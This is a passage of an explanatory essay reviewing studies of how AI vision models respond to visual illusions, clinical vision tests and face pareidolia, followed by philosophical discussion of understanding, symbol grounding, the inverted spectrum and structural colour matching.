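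| Kind | The same, after a statement that it is an illusion of length |
| Name | The same, after the name of the illusion |
| Truth | The same, after a statement that the lines are equal |

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking", a setting that lets a model generate intermediate text before it answers. He asked every question in three wordings, 16 times each. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four configurations, or 460,800 in total.

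For 13 of the illusions, the model could name one of two sides or answer "same". Watanabe measured the direction of the answers that named a side, pooling the normal and reversed pictures:

*D* = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

Suppose a model names a side 100 times for each version and answers "top" 80 of those times, whatever the picture shows. In the normal version, the illusion favours the top line, so the model names the illusion side 80 times and the other side 20 times. In the reversed version, the illusion favours the bottom line, so the model names the illusion side 20 times and the other side 80 times. The illusion side gets 100 of the 200 answers, and *D* is 0.5. Any other fixed preference gives the same result, as long as the model names a side equally often for both versions. But if it answered "top" to every normal picture and "same" to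 every reversed one, *D* would be 1.

The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. Reversing these pictures doesn't change the expected answer. For these illusions, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on control pictures from the share on illusion pictures. A model that reports movement in 95% of the pictures in each set scores zero.

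| Setting | Illusion answers to the physical question | Illusion answers after the truth | Average *D* after the truth | Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect after the truth, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 |

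An effect counts as stimulus-driven if the 95% confidence interval for *D* lies above 0.5, or the interval for the yes-or-no score lies above zero. Sonnet with thinking was the best setting, with 16 of the 25 illusions meeting this standard. Haiku without thinking gave many illusion answers, but its *D* was close to 0.5, so the side it named hardly depended on the picture.

Someone who knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal will say so when asked about their length, but will still say that one looks longer. The models' answers were similar in this respect. When the questions were about appearance, only the warning reduced the models' illusion answers, while naming the illusion or stating the truth did not.

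A false statement also had less influence on Sonnet when the illusion was present. On control pictures, about 84% of its side answers named the line that the statement falsely called longer. On illusion pictures, most side answers named the line that the illusion makes look longer, even though the statement called the other line longer.

The models' good answers to the physical question are harder to interpret, because the true answer in every normal and reversed picture was the textbook one. A model could have recalled it, as GPT-5 seems to have done. Watanabe included real differences of 10%, and the models detected at least 99% of them in every setting except Haiku without thinking, which detected 77%. But these differences appeared only in control pictures, which contained no illusion to recognise.

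A high *D* could also reflect textbook knowledge. A model could detect which way the arrowheads open, apply the rule that outward-opening ones make a line look longer, and get a *D* of 1 while encoding both lengths perfectly. Watanabe accepts that his data can't distinguish a human-like illusion from learned descriptions of how such figures look to people. Neither explanation easily accounts for the uneven results. Sonnet with thinking had a *D* of 1 for the Müller-Lyer lines after learning the truth, but 0.46 for the Ponzo illusion, another textbook case, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer.

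For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to control pictures too. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out create the impression of a triangle with no drawn edges. The wedges faced outwards in the control version, but the models still reported a triangle 90 to 100% of the time. They called the Fraser spiral a spiral even without the twist that makes its circles look like one, and reported movement in control versions of the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. Both models also usually reported rotation in the control version of the fifth figure, the rotating snakes. On the illusion pictures of the snakes, Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction in which people see them turn, whereas Haiku named the same direction whichever way people see them turn.

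Watanabe tested no people and took the expected answers from earlier research. Some of his drawings may cause weak illusions or none in people, so a model's failure to report an illusion doesn't always show a difference from human vision. The same developer made both models.

### Tests designed for patients

Clinical tests have an advantage because doctors already know how healthy people score on them. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes how Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave three models tests that a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. Of the 51 tests, 29 came from clinical batteries and 22 from experimental psychology. Published norms existed for 24, and the researchers recruited 60 people online to establish norms for the rest. Most of the pictures could not have appeared in the models' training data because the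 researchers scanned them from booklets that aren't available online or generated them from scratch.

A patient counts as impaired on a test if their score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. If healthy adults average 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the cut-off is 82%. When scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of healthy people fall below the cut-off on any one test, so a typical healthy person would fail about one test in 50. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each failed 18 of the 50 tests with a known standard deviation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed 16.

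On average, the models were slightly better than people at recognising objects, including objects shown as outlines or silhouettes. They were much worse at comparing the length or orientation of lines, matching unfamiliar shapes and separating shapes that overlap. For example, they could name letters shown separately but were much less accurate when the same letters overlapped.

According to Storrs, a person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes and patterns. But people with this condition usually have trouble recognising objects too. Some patients reportedly recognise objects but can't identify simple geometric shapes, a pattern Storrs calls incredibly rare. The models therefore show that a system can name objects as well as people do without the simpler visual skills that nearly always accompany object recognition in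 people.

The models may encode these simpler properties despite their scores. Storrs suggests that captions often name objects but seldom give the exact size, shape or position of lines. A model might then encode a line's length but have learned little about describing it. Huang and colleagues, who studied open-source models, argued that the image-processing part of the model captures such relations well enough but the text-producing part makes poor use of them. The format of the tests may also matter, because most naming tests involved object recognition, the models' strongest area. Some tests had only five items, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points.

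The three models date from 2024, and the results for newer ones come from different tests. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) used an eye chart for patients who can't read, made up of letter Es pointing up, down, left or right. They tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through the ordinary chat apps. Accuracy ranged from 43% for Gemini to 97% for GPT, both in their fast modes. In its fast mode, Claude got every E right on a chart where they all pointed down and every E wrong on a chart where they all pointed up, usually answering "down". The models nearly always gave one answer for a whole chart of identical letters, so far fewer than the study's 50,420 judgments are independent. The study had no human participants.

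*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap on 85 problems that include counting the regions or connected parts in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. *BabyVision* (2026) found that leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, struggled with visual tasks that young children solve easily. It attributes some of the failures to models reducing shapes to words, which loses small differences in curvature or position. *KidVis* (2026) tested models on ten kinds of task at a child's level and found that models with more parameters did not reliably do better.

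Models newer than those of 2024 therefore still have difficulty with simple visual tasks, but some of the original deficits may have shrunk. Older models were weak at comparing lengths, yet every setting in Watanabe's study detected a 10% difference between the Müller-Lyer lines once the arrowheads were removed.

### Faces in objects

Face pareidolia is seeing a face in something that has none, such as an electrical outlet. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked what kind of training might produce it. They used five VGG-16 networks that had never learned from text, so knowledge of what people report can't explain the results. The networks had learned to name objects, tell people apart, or do various combinations of these and simpler tasks.

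The researchers compared the networks' embeddings of 96 pictures with magnetoencephalography recordings from 22 people, which track the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The pictures showed real faces, objects that look like faces, and similar objects that don't. In people, the response to face-like objects most resembled the response to real faces after about 165 milliseconds. It resembled the response to ordinary objects more closely, and that similarity peaked later, at about 255 milliseconds.

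Networks that had learned to name objects matched the brain recordings best, with correlations of up to 0.14, against 0.08 at most for the others. Contrary to what Gupta and Dobs had expected, also learning to tell people apart didn't improve the match, but it did change which features the network used. When they mapped the pixels that the answer "face" depended on, they found that only the network trained on both tasks relied strongly on the "eyes", as people do. Gupta and Dobs suggest that people see faces in objects because human vision has to recognise both individual faces and many kinds of object. The result about the eyes supports this better than the low correlations do, but it comes from 32 pictures and one network of each kind.

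*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested models that choose between worded descriptions. The test used photographs of objects in which people had seen a nonhuman face, such as an animal's or a cartoon character's. Each model labelled the face-like part "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" or "other". Three controls were made from the same photographs: a piece of the background, the face-like part cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of its average colour. The table shows how often three vision-language models and a version of CLIP answered "human".

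| Model | Face-like part | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labeled about the same share of face-like parts as human, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on how the parts were arranged. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person every time, and it gave the same description when there was no picture.

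LLaVA-1.5's answers depended as much on the wording of the question as on the picture. When the question listed only the five category names, the model answered "human" for 11% of the face-like parts and 17% of the backgrounds. When the question included a note that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and "human" was widened to include such patterns, the model answered "human" for 96% of the face-like parts and every plain patch.

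People are open to suggestion too. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, cite experiments in which people led to expect faces or letters reported them in about a third of pure-noise images. Chen and colleagues had no human answers for their controls, so they can't show how far the models' response to suggestion differs from people's. The models they tested are also small and were old by 2026. The results still count against the general claim that vision-language models see faces in objects as people do, because even these few models gave similar answers for different reasons.

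### Controls for a tester

A tester who wants to know whether a model is subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion needs several controls:

1. Draw new figures, and reverse the arrowheads in half of them, to cancel any preference for one side.
2. Include lines without arrowheads, a blank picture and a question with no picture, to find out what the model answers when there is no illusion.
3. Make one line really longer in some of the illusion pictures, sometimes the line that the illusion favours and sometimes the other, so that the textbook answer is wrong.
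4. Ask both whether the lines are the same and whether they are different, in several wordings, and ask separately about their real and apparent lengths.
5. Give people the same pictures, questions and choice of answers, and allow for differences in viewing time.

Varying the strength of the illusion would help to distinguish a model's susceptibility to it from textbook knowledge. Suppose that people judge two lines equal when the one that would otherwise look shorter is 8% longer, or only 3% longer if the arrowheads are smaller. The textbook rule covers which line looks longer, but not these percentages. A model that switched its answer at about the same two points as people would therefore provide much better evidence of a human-like encoding of length than one that only identified the line that looks longer. Watanabe's drawing program can already vary the length and angle of the arrowheads,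 so people and models could be tested on the same pictures.

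## From matching performance to understanding and experience

A model that changed its answer at the same line lengths as people would probably encode length somewhat as they do. This wouldn't show that the model understands what a length is, or that the lines look any way to it. Similarly, if a face-matching network sorts photographs as an examiner does, it doesn't follow that the network understands that they show people, or that it has an experience when it processes one. A system has an experience if there is something it is like to be that system at that moment, as there is something it is like to see a red traffic light.

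To go from sorting photographs to understanding, the network needs labels that at least connect with the people in the photographs. On most accounts, it must also be able to use that connection for more than labelling. It is harder to say what else the network would need to have experiences, because understanding and experience might each exist without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, some philosophers might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding language.

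### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle denied that any program could by itself give a machine understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Supporters claimed that such a program literally understood the story and also explained how people understand stories.

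Searle imagines doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. Rules in English tell him which squiggles to hand out in response to which others. He identifies them only by their shapes.
3. The people outside call the incoming squiggles stories and questions, and the outgoing ones answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
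4. He is running the program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program isn't sufficient for understanding.

Searle's conclusion is broader than Block's about his table machine because it covers every program, not just one kind of processing. It implies that even a program strongly equivalent to a Chinese speaker would not understand Chinese merely by running.

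The systems reply is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that only the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if producing the right outputs were enough for a subsystem to understand, his stomach might understand too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

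Searle infers that because he doesn't understand, nothing inside him does either. That kind of inference isn't always reliable. A person's visual system works out depth from small differences between the two eyes' images, yet few people could do the geometry. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, but he has no independent test to show that it doesn't. His example shows that perfect answers don't prove understanding, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that no program could understand.

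The robot reply is more relevant to image classifiers. In it, the computer has a camera, arms and legs, so its symbols have causal links with the world. Searle answers that, inside the room, he could receive some symbols from a camera and hand out some that move the robot's legs without knowing either fact, and he would still be matching shapes.

He could run VGG-16 in the same way. He would receive 150,528 numbers without knowing that they came from a photograph. The first layer applies 64 filters, each with 27 weights, at 50,176 positions, which requires about 87 million multiplications, or nearly three years of work at one per second. After completing the remaining layers, he would write down the number of a category. By his argument, training on images brings the network no closer to understanding. A critic could reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about whether such a large calculation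 could amount to understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He holds that understanding depends on a brain's causal powers, and that other materials might have the same powers. But he identifies no property that a researcher could look for in a computer, so his argument can't show which of two classifiers comes closer to understanding. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the argument more cautiously, to mark the limits of symbol manipulation but not to rule out human-level machine intelligence, and suggests that real understanding might be indistinguishable from a simulation of it.

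### Symbols that need something outside themselves

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, turns the Chinese room into a more specific problem. It asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher it, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language this way would never find out what anything meant. A program that handles only symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner.

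Harnad proposes to ground symbols in two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are analogues of sensory input, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. They let a system judge how alike two horses look. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they might be mistaken for, and they let the system name a horse. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples.

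An image classifier therefore connects its names to more than other words, because pictures of horses cause it to answer "horse". But Harnad says that such names are still "just an inert taxonomy". "Horse" is only a response that the network reliably gives to horses, and doesn't yet mean "this is a horse". To give it that meaning, the system must combine names into descriptions. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and could then recognise a zebra without having seen one before.

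Harnad and Searle disagree about whether arguments about symbol manipulation apply to neural networks. Harnad treats networks as nonsymbolic because their patterns of activation don't combine according to a formal grammar, so such arguments don't apply to them directly. Searle's argument covers anything that someone could carry out by following formal rules. He applies it even to an imagined system of water pipes and valves that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. An image classifier partly solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem but doesn't answer Searle's argument.

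Even Harnad's partial solution depends on which features the network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon network grounded "star" in a location, and a classifier that identifies people by their eyebrows grounds each name in that person's eyebrows. Tests with altered pictures therefore matter for claims about meaning as well as representation.

Researchers disagree about whether language models need to solve the symbol grounding problem at all. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they circumvent it. On this account, people have already grounded the words they write by handling objects and by being accountable to one another for what they say, and a model trained on their texts relies on that grounding without adding to it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) instead treats grounding as something that may develop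 inside language and multimodal models, and looks for it there.

An image classifier falls between these two cases. Its pictures connect it to objects without relying on words, but people took, selected and labelled those pictures, and the network never handles anything. A vision-language model can also combine names into descriptions, as Harnad requires, but his full behavioural test is harder. A system has to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. The 2024 models that named objects well but couldn't reliably compare the lengths of two lines would fail this test.

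### Understanding as a set of abilities

Another approach treats understanding as a matter of degree and measures it by what a system can do. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe human understanding as based on concepts, which they treat as compact mental models of what things are and what causes what. Such models let people do several things:

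- apply what they know to new situations and draw analogies
- work out what would have happened if something had been different
- intervene in the world to test an idea
- explain what they understand to someone else

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes assessing understanding through a system's answers and explanations, with questions that depend on what the assessor wants to know. On this account, a system can understand a subject partly, or understand some questions about it and not others. Searle accepts that understanding has degrees, since he understands English well, French less well and German worse, but he insists that the computer's understanding "is zero".

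A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an earlier language model that did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they removed these clues, BERT's performance fell to about chance. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that, for very large models, any such test might contain correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding.

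A tester can respond by breaking suspected correlations, as researchers do with altered pictures. But Block's table machine could still pass, even on explanations and "what if" questions, so a tester who wants to rule it out also has to examine how a system produces its answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on evidence from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. They argue that this evidence increasingly undermines the view that language models are mere imitators, provided that a theory of understanding connects the separate findings. They divide understanding into tiers rather than treating it as all or nothing. They also report that models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel for the same purpose. A model could therefore contain both an orderly mechanism that deserves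 to count towards understanding and a collection of shortcuts.

Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that there are several kinds of understanding. Large models may succeed by using correlations on a scale that no person could handle, while people rely on little data and simple causal models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might then have a nonhuman kind of understanding that suits its problem. This view avoids treating human thought as the only standard. But if every accurate predictor has its own kind of understanding, the word adds nothing to "accurate". It is informative only if we specify what the system's way of working lets it do beyond the original task, and where that way of working fails.

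Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. In a 2022 survey of 480 people in natural-language processing, cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write.

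### What a face network would have to do

These accounts make different demands on a network that already matches faces accurately.

| Account | What the network needs beyond matching or naming faces | How someone might check |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers by which a brain understands, which no program supplies | No behavioural test would be enough |
| Harnad | Grounded names that it can combine | Describe an unfamiliar face as "like Ann's, but with a beard" and ask it to find the photograph |
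| Abilities | Transfer, explanation and correct responses to changes | Ask how a face would look in other lighting or ten years later, then compare the answer with a real photograph |
| Beckmann and Queloz | An internal organisation that unifies many cases | Look for a mechanism that links different views of one person |
| Several kinds of understanding | A way of handling faces that extends beyond the original task, possibly unlike ours | Map which new tasks it can do and which changes defeat it |

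The network in Phillips and colleagues' study produces only a distance between two photographs. It can't describe a face or explain a match, so it fails Harnad's condition and most of the ability tests. Guo and colleagues' inverse-rendering network goes a little further, because it recovers a synthetic face's shape, pose and lighting separately. A program could change the lighting, keep the other settings and redraw the face, so the combined system could answer a simple "what if" question about synthetic faces.

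Understanding faces as humans do requires much more. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that face recognition software doesn't understand that faces belong to bodies, what facial expressions do in social life, or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation. A network doesn't need to encode any of this to match photographs. An examiner and the network could therefore agree on every pair of photographs, and even represent faces with the same distances between them, while only the examiner understood that a face is part of a person.

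A current vision-language model can answer questions about bodies, expressions and figures of speech, so the objection to face recognition software doesn't apply to it unchanged. Its explanations still need checking, because it could have learned to produce them from the many remarks about faces in texts. If the model says that two photographs match because of the ears, a tester can cover the ears or swap them for another person's. If the answer doesn't depend on the ears but the model still cites them, its explanation is a plausible remark about faces in general rather than an account of how it made the match.

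### The inverted spectrum

Passing all these tests would still leave open whether the network has any experience. Colour is a useful case because psychologists have measured in detail how people judge colours to be related. The philosopher John Locke raised the possibility that two people use colour words in the same way but have different experiences. Both call tomatoes red and grass green, but a tomato looks to one of them as grass looks to the other. They never disagree, because they learned the words from the same objects. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum.

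A simple map of colours shows why such a swap could be hard to detect. The map places red at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), yellow at (0, 1) and blue at (0, −1), so red is 2 units from green and 1.41 from both yellow and blue. If red and green change places, these distances stay the same, and so would a person's similarity judgments.

Other swaps would be noticeable, because real colours aren't arranged so evenly. Yellow is much closer to white than blue is. Someone whose experiences of yellow and blue were swapped would say a lemon looks less like white paper than a blueberry does, and a similarity test would reveal this.

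In 1999, the psychologist Stephen Palmer generalised the point as the "isomorphism constraint". Two sets of experiences are isomorphic if the relations within one exactly match those within the other. Behaviour can reveal these relations, such as which colours look alike, but it can't distinguish between two sets of experiences that have the same relations. It can therefore show the structure of a person's colour experience but not its quality. Palmer also imagined a "colour machine" that reproduces the structure without having any experience.

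Several philosophers replied to Palmer in the same year. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that two different sets of experiences could not share all their relations, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) objects that the colour machine is far too simple to have the same structure as human colour experience. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) accepts the constraint but argues that colour experience also depends on relations with things other than colours. Red might be connected with warmth or alarm, and a swap that preserved all the distances between colours could still disturb those connections.

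### Matching colours without their names

Comparing the structure of colour in people and models raises a technical problem. RSA, the usual comparison of distances, tells the program in advance which red in one system corresponds to which red in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, removed this information. Their program received two tables of distances with no colour names and had to work out which colours corresponded. It looked for the matching that minimised:

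mismatch = Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one system, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching *i* with *k*. The sum covers every combination of colours. If each colour has exactly one partner, minimising the sum means minimising the squared differences between corresponding distances.

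For example, people might place red and orange 2 apart, orange and blue 6 apart, and red and blue 7 apart. A model might have three unnamed colours, X, Y and Z, with X and Y 6 apart, Y and Z 3 apart, and X and Z 7 apart. If X is matched with blue, Y with orange and Z with red, the only mismatch is between 2 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 1. Swapping red and orange raises the total to 3, and every other matching gives at least 25. With 93 colours, there are about 10^144 possible matchings, so the researchers ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the best result.

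They used similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. The language models received each pair of colours as hex codes, strings of letters and digits that specify amounts of red, green and blue light, and rated the difference from 0 to 7. The researchers also tested two standard colour formulas, RGB and LAB, to see whether simple calculations would do as well. The table compares each set of distances with those of people with typical colour vision. Random guessing would match about one colour in 93.

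| Source of distances | Correlation (RSA) | Colours matched without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's correlation was only slightly higher than the LAB formula's, but the program correctly matched 85 of GPT-4's 93 colours and 4 of the formula's. The method therefore detected agreement in fine structure that the correlation did not show. The matching rate was slightly lower when GPT-4 received coloured patches instead of codes.

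Words and vision don't always agree this precisely. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare people's visual judgments of materials with verbal descriptions, and found that the two matched for broad categories but not for individual stimuli.

### What a structuralist can infer

Structuralists about experience hold that the quality of an experience depends entirely on its relations to other experiences. If they are right, Palmer's gap between structure and quality disappears. Suppose GPT-4 has colour experiences and its ratings reflect the relations among them. A structuralist could then infer that red looks to GPT-4 much as it does to people with typical colour vision. Someone who thinks quality can vary independently of structure couldn't make that inference.

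The study supports neither supposition. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4's internal representations of colour resemble people's, because they had access to its ratings but not its embeddings. They also began their question by telling the model that people had described colours using hex codes, so it may have estimated what people would say. It could have learned a good deal about that from text, just as a model can learn how people describe illusions.

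Matching structure also doesn't show that a system has any experience. A spreadsheet of the average human ratings has exactly the same distances between colours as the people who supplied them, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet experiences red. A structuralist therefore needs a separate account of which systems have experiences. Colour-blind people certainly have them, yet their colour structure matched that of people with typical vision far less well than GPT-4's did, so the degree of match can't measure how likely a system is to have experiences.

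The result bears more clearly on the inverted spectrum in people. If exchanging reds and greens left every distance unchanged, the program could have found the correct matching rather than the inverted one only by chance. Its success suggests that the average human colour space isn't perfectly symmetrical, so similarity judgments would be more likely to reveal an inversion. But the result can't rule out entirely different experiences with the same asymmetrical structure, a possibility that Harrison considers incoherent.

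This study also covered only the relations among 93 colours. If colour experience also depends on connections with warmth, alarm or ripe fruit, a structuralist would want a model to match people on those too. A language model might do so without experiencing anything, because people have written about these connections.
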